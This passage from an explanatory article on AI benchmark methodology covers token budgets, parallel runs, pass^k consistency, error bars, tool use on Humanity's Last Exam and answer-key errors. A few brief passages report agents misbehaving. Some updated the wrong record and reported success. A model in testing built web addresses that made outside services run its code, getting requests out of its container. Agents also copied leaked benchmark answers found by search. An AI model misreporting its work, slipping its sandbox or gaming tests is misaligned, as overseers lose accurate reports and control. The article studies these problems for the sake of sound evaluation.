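McFadyen and colleagues then asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on one run or divided equally among ten independent runs. The figures for ten runs are pass@10, so a real system would need a perfect selector to reach them. The last column shows the total budget at which ten short runs overtook one long one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total budget | Ten runs ahead from (tokens) |
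|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The top two benchmarks are stateless, meaning the model has no working environment to keep track of. It reads a question and answers it, so a new run can start on the problem immediately. In the other three, the model works on a computer where its files and earlier results remain available. Ten separate runs each have to explore the project and rebuild whatever the task requires, and with only a tenth of the budget, a run may end before it reaches the difficult part.

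Starting over also helps a model that is stuck. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a single run rarely used up its token budget, because the model began to repeat itself and AISI's rule ended the run. With ten runs, the model has ten chances to start from a different idea. The comparison therefore matches token budgets but not tokens used, since the single run often left most of its budget unused.

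Part of the HealthBench gain may come from errors by the grader, a small language model called GPT-4o-mini. When AISI compared a sample of its scores with the consensus of two stronger models, 17% were too high by more than 0.2 and 18% were too low by more than 0.2. Pass@10 needs only one run to score above the threshold, so errors that raise a score affect it more than errors that lower one. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which limits the effect, but it could still be substantial. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, as the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

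### Do small budgets hide progress?

McFadyen and colleagues think extra tokens help newer models more than older ones, so a small budget would skew comparisons between them as well as lower scores. On every benchmark they analysed task by task, later models solved more of the tasks, often including harder ones, and on all but HealthBench they solved them more consistently. Later models used fewer tokens on only four of six benchmarks.

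AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. This held in its cybersecurity puzzles and in software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where a stronger model could outscore a weaker one. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens.

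The token budget can greatly affect estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's time horizon, here the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the cybersecurity puzzles, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in this set, which AISI had earlier put at 12 hours.

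The evidence is weaker outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with extra tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks, and compared this rate with release dates. The rank correlation was 0.94 on the puzzles and 0.60 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each figure except the one for the puzzles is based on six models.

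Newer models tended to gain less than older ones from ten parallel runs on all five main benchmarks, the opposite of the pattern for longer runs. On FrontierMath, three recent models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, probably because they were more often right the first time. A single-attempt evaluation can therefore exaggerate a new model's lead over an old one that would have partly caught up with more tries.

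### Scores as curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish scores over a range of budgets and compare models at equal budgets. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, called for the same change in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. He argued that "single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends" and proposed plotting performance against compute. He also wanted developers' safety frameworks to allow for realistic uses with a lot of compute. METR (2026) cited his appeal when it introduced the expenditure horizon, the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money.

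In its review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) says that evaluators can report a single score at a reasonable budget if a larger budget does not raise the score, but that they need to show how the score changes with budget if larger budgets keep raising it.

Curves of score against token budget also show whether the leading model changes as the budget grows. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20B came first with 94.9%. Much of this change occurred because answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong. The study shows that rankings can depend on the budget, but its limits are much smaller than AISI's, so it doesn't show how often this happens among frontier models.

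Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran every model afresh at each token limit, and sometimes a model lost a correct answer when the limit was raised. AISI's curves could not have shown this. They also differ from separate tests at each limit because, as METR points out, an agent that knows its token budget is small may work differently. The point at 1 million tokens on AISI's FrontierMath curve comes from runs that could continue to 10 million, and a model that knew it had to stop at 1 million might have chosen a quicker method.

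The buyers' objection to headline scores from parallel attempts also applies to scores at 10 million tokens, a budget most people do not plan to use. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compares such results to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. From METR's cost data for GPT-5, he estimates that the model cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as a software engineer. He warns that the figures for OpenAI's models might be based on prices that are too high.

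However, a run with a large token budget can cost close to what people ordinarily spend on a task. AISI's cybersecurity runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, which records the cost of users' own tasks on a site for comparing agents, gave a median of $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting in October 2026. The median was $0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna at its low setting. According to Arena, a typical task is building a simple front end for a website, which takes several minutes. An average run at AISI's budget therefore costs about as much as one or two ordinary tasks with the most expensive model, or about a thousand with Luna.

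METR researchers argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, on the joelbkr blog, that an AI should be able to use tokens until it stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, a person might need a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while the agents spent at most a few dollars per run. A larger budget would not be enough on every benchmark, though. On PostTrainBench, where agents have 10 hours to train a model, several stopped on their own after two to four hours.

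A published curve lets readers find the score for the budget relevant to them. A company that spends a dollar per task can look up the result for a dollar, while a safety team can see what an attacker with much more money could achieve. AISI and the security company Irregular also suggest reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this figure first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises as failing runs use up more tokens. A buyer could set the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

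The evaluator has to pay for long runs in any case. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public agent leaderboard at $40,000 for 21,730 runs, slightly fewer than AISI made in its main experiment. A low token limit can also keep a test useful after models have become too good for it. In 2026, AISI still used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for its regular series of cybersecurity time horizons, because without it the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

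## Repeated runs: Humanity's First Exam

Evaluators can also repeat a test to measure how often the model gets it right, without choosing among the answers. Google researchers did this with 544 questions that most people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every repeat.

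The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but not the task. More than half of the questions come with an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

### How the exam measures consistency

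Every model answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues use these runs to estimate pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a question all succeed. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimate is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), which is the share of the 15 possible sets of four runs in which every answer is correct. Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0.

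The exam's main measure, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. It multiplies the estimates for the four questions and averages the result over all families. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 runs lowers that family's score from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Four attempts at one question (pass^4) | Four attempts at all four questions (family pass^4) |
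|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

The repeats account for little of the fall from 97% to 86%. Requiring four correct attempts at a question lowers these models' scores by 1.3 points on average, and requiring the same on all four questions in a family lowers them by almost 10 more. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies from run to run. It gets the same 11 or so questions (about 2%) wrong nearly every time, and so fails about 10 of the 136 families. Weaker models vary more. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

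Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one question in practically every family. This is a lenient test, because a model needs only one correct answer in 16 attempts at four different questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three questions combined. Reviewers had checked that the variant was clear and set the same task. Even so, a question that most models fail is probably harder for them than the others in its family, and chance is unlikely to explain the failures.

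The top models get one of these questions wrong about 3% of the time when asked once, so the 86% also doesn't reflect how often a user would see an error. Everyday questions would probably cause even fewer errors, because "Humanity's First Exam" kept only questions that at least one model on a panel of older models had failed. Scores would also have been higher with families of two questions instead of four.

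The description of the questions as "easy for people" also needs qualifying. Four people tried each original question without tools, typically taking about a minute, and the researchers kept it only if at least three of them got it right. People answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly, which is lower than the best models scored on a single attempt. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeats, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

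Consistency also depends on the protocol. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's single-attempt accuracy from 90.9% to 95.6% and its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. Family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision tasks. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them.

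### What averaging does to a score

Every run has the same expected score, which is the model's chance of answering each question correctly, averaged over all the questions. Anthropic's average over 10 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore gave the model no advantage over a single run.

Averaging only makes the score steadier. For a mean over n questions and k runs, the variance is

Var(p_q)/n + E[p_q(1 − p_q)]/(nk)

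where E means the average over questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this reasoning for tests of language models, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the formula for agents. The first term is the uncertainty that comes from having these n questions and not others of the same kind. Only more questions reduce it. The second term is the luck of individual runs, which shrinks as k grows. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the expected score.

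Suppose two models both average 80% on a test with 30 questions. One has an 80% chance of solving each question. The other always solves the same 24 questions and never solves the remaining six.

| | 80% chance on every question | Always solves the same 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with one run | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Standard error with ten runs | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
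| Expected best of ten runs | 90.5% | 80% |

All the uncertainty in the first model's score comes from random variation between runs, and averaging ten runs removes most of it. The second model scores 24 out of 30 every time, so more runs would not reduce its standard error, which reflects uncertainty about how well it would do on other questions. An evaluator who only cares about these 30 questions can ignore that uncertainty, but few evaluators do.

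Real models lie in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Unlimited repeats could remove only the variance between runs, about 22% of the total, which would make the standard error about 12% smaller. Adding tasks would be a better use of any remaining budget.

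The formula also makes it unsurprising that Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. At 77%, the middle of that range, chance alone can give a single run a standard error of up to 3.0 points, which is the distance to either end. According to Epoch, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of a test like this. Averaging 8 runs reduces the standard error from chance to at most 1.1 points, and averaging 32 reduces it to at most 0.5.

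Miller advises against trying to remove the luck by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word, because this can change the expected score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a drastic case on SWE-bench Verified, where the coding model DeepSWE-preview, run with one harness, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its runs at zero still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, since the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences.

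Error bars can also be too narrow if they treat related questions as independent. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it, so those questions provide less information than unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for this grouping. Kelly and colleagues make a similar correction by treating each family as a unit. Their 95% margins are 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol. The intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the models differ, because both took the same test. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which cancels much of the uncertainty about the choice of questions when both models tend to miss the same ones.

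### Reporting the best run

Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score with luck that averaging would remove. If an evaluator ran both models from the 30-question example ten times and published each one's best result, the first model's expected score would be 90.5%, about 10.5 points too high, while the second would still score 80%. The less consistent model would appear clearly better, although both get the same share of questions right on average.

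The effect is smaller on longer tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperatures, ten times for each combination. Choosing the best run would have raised Qwen3-32B's score from 23.9% to 26.4% in one harness, and Devstral-2's from 63.5% to 65.0% in the other. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single lucky run can therefore produce the 2- or 3-point improvement that developers often present as progress.

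*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the number of runs needed to avoid this mistake on SWE-bench Verified, which is about 9 to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs because the standard error from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Best-run scores can hide a difference between models as well as create one. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80 in their best runs of an expense-reimbursement task, but Qwen could not repeat that score.

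Luck can also affect recorded results when nobody picks the best run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compares a benchmark's recorded single-run results with later repeats. The repeats scored lower on average where the benchmark had recorded a success and the results varied, and higher where it had recorded a failure. This is regression to the mean, because a task on the list of successes is more likely than average to have had a lucky run. The overall score may still be fair, but a company that uses the list to decide which tasks to automate will find that the agent sometimes fails some of them. The agent passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

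### Consistency in agents

In τ-bench, the 2024 test that introduced pass^k, the agent changes records in a company's database, and the evaluator compares the final database with the correct one. Two benchmarks from 2026 use pass^k to test newer models on similar work.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involve calling other programs over the web, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each model tried each task five times. The share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's pass^5 was 26.3 points below its average score, while the gap for frontier models was 1.8 to 3.8 points. A leaderboard that counted the best of five attempts would have made GPT-5.4-mini look almost as good as the frontier models.

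*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%, so it must be very reliable on nearly half of the tasks and either unreliable on the others or unable to solve them. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, 9 points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.6%, 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

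Some of this inconsistency comes from outside the agents. As in τ-bench, a second language model plays the user, and it words its replies differently in each attempt. In an audit of 19,390 of its messages, two other models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Li and colleagues also count technical faults as failures. Over 20 attempts, a 1% fault rate would by itself limit pass^20 to 82%.

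### Which measure suits which use

Average success is usually the right measure when a person checks each result. A programmer who reads every patch and asks again when one is wrong mainly wants to know how many will be wrong, which is one in five at 80% average success. This assumes the programmer notices the errors. In the business tasks, many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, and some agents updated the wrong record and reported success. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message would miss these failures.

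Pass^k is more useful when nobody checks the output, especially for a job that recurs. Suppose a company wants an agent to do a set of jobs every night. The model with an 80% chance on every job has a 33% chance of completing any given job five nights in a row. The model that always solves the same 80% completes those jobs every night and fails the rest on the first night, so a short trial is enough to find the jobs it can do. A short trial of the first model is misleading, because about a third of the jobs will succeed five times in a row but only about 1% will succeed twenty times in a row. Wan and colleagues add that an agent's best attempt is a poor guide to its value when its actions take effect in other systems, because it often cannot retry without consequences.

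Average success still matters for unattended work. If a company receives 1,000 different refund requests and the agent handles each one once, both models will get about 200 wrong, whatever their pass^k, although the consistent model's mistakes may be easier to guard against. Neither measure distinguishes failing to pay a refund from paying it to the wrong customer, so the company also has to look at what happens when the agent fails.

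## Search and code tools: Humanity's Last Exam

A model that can search the web takes a different test from one that answers from memory, even when the questions are the same. Humanity's Last Exam is a useful case because several developers have published scores for the same model with and without tools. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from classics to quantum chemistry. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because the best models had nearly perfect scores on older tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000.

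Every question has one answer that a grader can check. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 text-only questions, of which 24% are multiple-choice and 76% ask for a short exact answer. The remaining questions include an image. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers also required questions to be "non-searchable" so that a model could not pass by looking up the answers.

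### What each tool does

Without tools, a model has to recall every fact and carry out every calculation in its own text. A search tool lets it look facts up by running queries and opening pages, but it has to work out what information is missing, find it and judge whether the source is reliable. With a code tool, the model can write a program to do the arithmetic, as long as it sets up the problem correctly.

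Search helps most when a question is hard because it depends on a rare fact. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 144 of the exam's short-answer physics questions and removed 45 that did not require several steps of physical reasoning. Some of these asked for details that a physicist would look up, such as the exponents in little-known theories. On the remaining 99, a search might turn up a useful formula, but the model would still have to work out how to apply it.

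Code helps when a problem has many cases to count or equations that are tedious to solve by hand. It can also help with images, because a program can enlarge and measure part of a picture. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with a code container and a cropping tool, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

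The rule against searchable questions was meant to exclude questions that a quick search could answer. An agent that can read dozens of papers and run calculations on what it finds may solve a question that no single search would answer. Tools should therefore raise scores somewhat even if the question writers followed the rule.

### How Grok 4 reached 50%

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it announced that the multi-agent version, Grok 4 Heavy, was the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. The standard model scored about half that without tools. The three scores on the full exam come from Scientific American, and the text-only score comes from xAI's *Grok 4* (2025).

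| System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 without tools | All | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 with tools | All | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | All | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | Text only | 50.7% |

Tools added 13.2 points, parallel agents 5.8, and leaving out the image questions 6.3. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes the 44.4% as a score without tools, but xAI's chart of full-exam results is labeled "with Python and Internet tools", so the table is probably right.

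The last step involved no improvement in the system. If the same version of Heavy produced both of its scores, it correctly answered about 1,094 of the 2,158 text questions and about 16 of the 342 with images, or 5%. The text-only score did not reflect this weakness. xAI mentioned the subset in one passage of its announcement but not in the sentence about being first to 50%. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* cites the mixing of full and text-only scores as one reason for creating a separate leaderboard.

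Tools raised the scores of Grok 4's rivals by much less. DeepLearning.AI lists a rise from 21.6% to 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 21% to 24.9% for OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 therefore led Gemini by 3.8 points without tools and 11.7 with them. xAI had trained Grok 4 to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training may explain part of the difference, and so may the quality of each company's search tool.

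### Paired scores from 2026

By autumn 2026, the best models scored far higher without tools than Grok 4 Heavy had with them. The table gives scores with and without tools for three Claude models from Anthropic and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, an open-weight Chinese model. The DeepSeek scores come from the developer's own model card, as recorded in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Net share of failures removed |
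|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | +6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | +7.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | +17.3 | 30% |

In this group, the models that scored lowest without tools gained the most from them. DeepSeek's model was 18.2 points behind Fable 5.1 without tools but only 5.0 behind with them. One likely reason is that search gives both models access to the same facts, and the model that had learned fewer of them benefits more. Chartography shows the same narrowing, with Fable 5.1 leading Opus 5 by 13.0 points without tools and 3.2 with them. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Grok 4 started ahead of its rivals and also gained the most.

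Anthropic's comparisons with and without tools are fairly well controlled, since both configurations had the same limit of one million tokens and the same model graded the answers. The shared limit matters because the UK AI Security Institute raised scores on this exam by about 12 points with larger token budgets and no tools. A developer that added tools and a larger budget together could easily attribute too much of the gain to the tools. DeepSeek's card does not describe the tools, so its 17.3-point gain is harder to interpret.

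Even Anthropic's paired scores do not separate the effect of search from that of code, because the model had either both tools or neither. To measure each tool's contribution, a developer would have to run the exam twice more, once with search alone and once with code alone. The gains are also net figures. A model might solve ten more questions with search and lose three because it relied on bad pages, and the scores would show only a gain of seven.

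Other developers publish less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.2% with tools and gives no score without them. That is lower than Fable 5.1's score without tools, but we cannot tell whether Astra has less knowledge, searches less effectively or was tested under stricter conditions. Google DeepMind now reports scores on an edition called HLE-Diamond: 71.3% for Gemini 4 Neon, 67.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its results table does not define the edition or mention tools, so these scores cannot be added to either column above.

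Safeguards can change a score as much as tools do. In an independent test described in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If the test counted refusals as wrong, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the 57.8% Anthropic reported without tools.

### AIME with and without Python

Mathematics is a cleaner example, because a model that can run Python but not search the web gets no new facts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.0% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100% with code execution. The competition has 30 problems, so the model missed about four on average without Python and none with it.

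One AIME problem asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* uses it to argue that AIME scores with Python should be disregarded. A short script can solve the problem in about a second, with almost no number theory, by finding the remainder of every cube on division by 3⁷, going through the 531,441 pairs of a and b, and looking up how many values of c complete each pair.

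Without a computer, the solver needs a way to count the triples without checking each one. Of the numbers from 1 to 729, 486 are not multiples of 3. Their cubes all leave different remainders on division by 3⁷, and these are exactly the remainders one more or one less than a multiple of 9, so a valid triple contains either two such numbers or none. If it contains two, the multiple of 3 and one of the other numbers determine the last, which gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples. If all three are multiples of 3, the solver can divide out a factor of 27 and repeat the argument, which gives another 531,441. The total is 885,735, and the competition asked for its last three digits.

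Both methods give the right answer, but only the one without a computer demonstrates the skill the competition was designed to test. Epoch points out that the organisers wrote the problems for people working by hand and never meant them to be hard for someone who can program. The score with Python measures whether a model can turn a competition problem into a working program. That skill is useful, but AIME tests it poorly because the programs are too easy. Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 100% with code, although they were 8 points apart without tools.

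Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 used 64,000 reasoning tokens in the Python configuration but gave no figure for the run without Python. If the budgets differed, some of the 13-point difference could come from longer reasoning.

Code makes less difference on research-level problems. ArXivMath takes its questions from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 91.3% on it without tools and 93.9% with them. Over four runs of 49 problems, that is five more correct answers out of 196. The model was already close to the maximum without tools, which left them little room to help. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the abstracts were in the model's training data.

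### When a search finds the answers

Unlike an agent with only Python, an agent with search may come across a public benchmark's questions while looking for facts, because they are online, often with their answers. According to Zoom, search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam as well as blogs and papers that discuss it.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a web address that contains the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The agent has learned nothing about the answer yet, but its search has moved from the question's subject to the benchmark itself. In a more serious case, the agent opens a page with material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst case, the page contains the answer and the agent only has to copy it. A single attempt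 can involve all three.

Developers try to prevent this with blocklists. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam contains sources known to discuss the exam, and it applies to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. If it applied only to search results, an agent could still reach a blocked page through a link. Anthropic also has another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript and flag attempts that appear to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong.

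Anthropic also limited the page-opening tool to web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. In internal tests, a model with a less restricted tool could build addresses that made outside services run its code, letting it send requests from outside its container.

A blocklist blocks only sources that someone has already found. In 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, after an improved check found cases that the original had missed. In the multi-agent configuration, the new check flagged 11 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions (0.9%) because the system had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran those questions. The system still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

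In the single-agent configuration, the check found three more cases. Anthropic marked these as wrong without running them again, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had treated the 11 multi-agent cases the same way, the multi-agent score would have dropped by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Running the questions again is fairer, since a leaked answer does not prove that the agent needed it. Marking them wrong, as Anthropic does on Humanity's Last Exam, takes less work and probably makes the final score slightly too low.

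These corrections are far smaller than the gains from tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the Claude models' gains. This evidence does not apply to developers that use no blocklist or do not check transcripts. It also covers only cases that Anthropic's check could detect, and the earlier version of that check missed some.

### Wrong answers in the exam

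Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, cites a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Neither audit covers mathematics or the humanities, so neither gives an error rate for the whole exam.

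Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. If 16% of the official answers were wrong throughout the exam, as in the physics sample, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%. If all of Fable 5.1's 65.0% came from questions with sound answers, it would have got about 77% of those questions right. Correcting the key could then raise its score by about 12 points, which is more than tools added for any of the Claude models. Errors on this scale also cast doubt on Live Science's report that experts score around 90% in their own fields, which would be difficult in chemistry or biology if nearly a third of the official answers were wrong.

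Search makes the effect of these errors less predictable. When the official answer is wrong, an agent loses the point if it finds the right answer in the current literature, but gets the point if it finds a leaked copy of the official answer and repeats it.

Several revised editions have followed. The Center for AI Safety publishes HLE-Rolling, an updated edition that had 2,477 questions when *FUSE* (2026) used it, 394 of which required images. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a more thorough revision. Its reviewers checked each question, answer and explanation for faults, including missing assumptions, incomplete answers and reasoning that contradicts the stated result. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 went into a revised set, and 689 remained uncertain. The original answers may be correct for more than the 27% of questions that passed, because a question with a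 correct answer can still have a faulty explanation. Faulty explanations do not affect scores, since the exam's scoring does not use them.

Scores on these editions are not directly comparable with scores on the original. Correcting an answer gives credit to models that were already right, but clearer wording can make a question easier, and removing uncertain questions changes the mix of subjects. *ATLAS* reports results on a small sample, the first 100 of the 668 questions that passed. To measure the effect of a revision, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same questions before and after the changes. Google's tables do not allow this comparison for HLE-Diamond because they do not include scores on the original exam.

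### When tools belong in the score

People who favor including tools in the score point out that users have them. Grok 4 came with built-in search and code execution, and a customer who asks it a hard chemistry question wants the right answer, with or without tools. A score without tools is of limited use to that customer and can mislead. Someone choosing between DeepSeek's model and Fable 5.1 for research with web access would see an 18-point gap on the test without tools, when the gap with tools was 5 points.

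This argument holds only if the tools in the test resemble the ones in the product. A company that runs a model offline on confidential files gets the model's performance without search, so a developer's score with tools will overstate how well the model performs there. The questions must also resemble the user's work. Search is most useful for finding things that somebody has already written down, so a gain on exam questions may not carry over to unsolved problems.

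The opposing view is that tools hide what the exam was built to measure, which "Humanity's Last Exam" describes as the gap between models and human experts on academic questions. The score without tools is better for a researcher who wants to know whether a new model has learned more than the last one. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by 3.1 points without tools but by only 1.2 with them. Scores without tools are also easier to compare over time. With search, the same model could score higher a year later because more web pages discuss the questions.

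Even without tools, it is unclear what the exam measures. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models' answers to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions. A single general factor accounted for most of the pattern in the answers, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the results. A model's subscores in chemistry and history are therefore weak evidence of separate abilities in those subjects. The study covers only these questions, but it weakens the claim that the exam without tools is a pure test of expert knowledge.

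The case against tools is much stronger for AIME, because Python does the work that makes many of the problems hard, and a programming test can already show how well a model programs. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores with and without tools are both informative, as long as the developer publishes them alongside the token limit, the blocklist and the edition of the exam.

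## Harness settings: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can change a model's score even when it offers no tools, because it controls how much the model can see of its own earlier work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two memory settings had almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games. Five weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, which also cost less to run.

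### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

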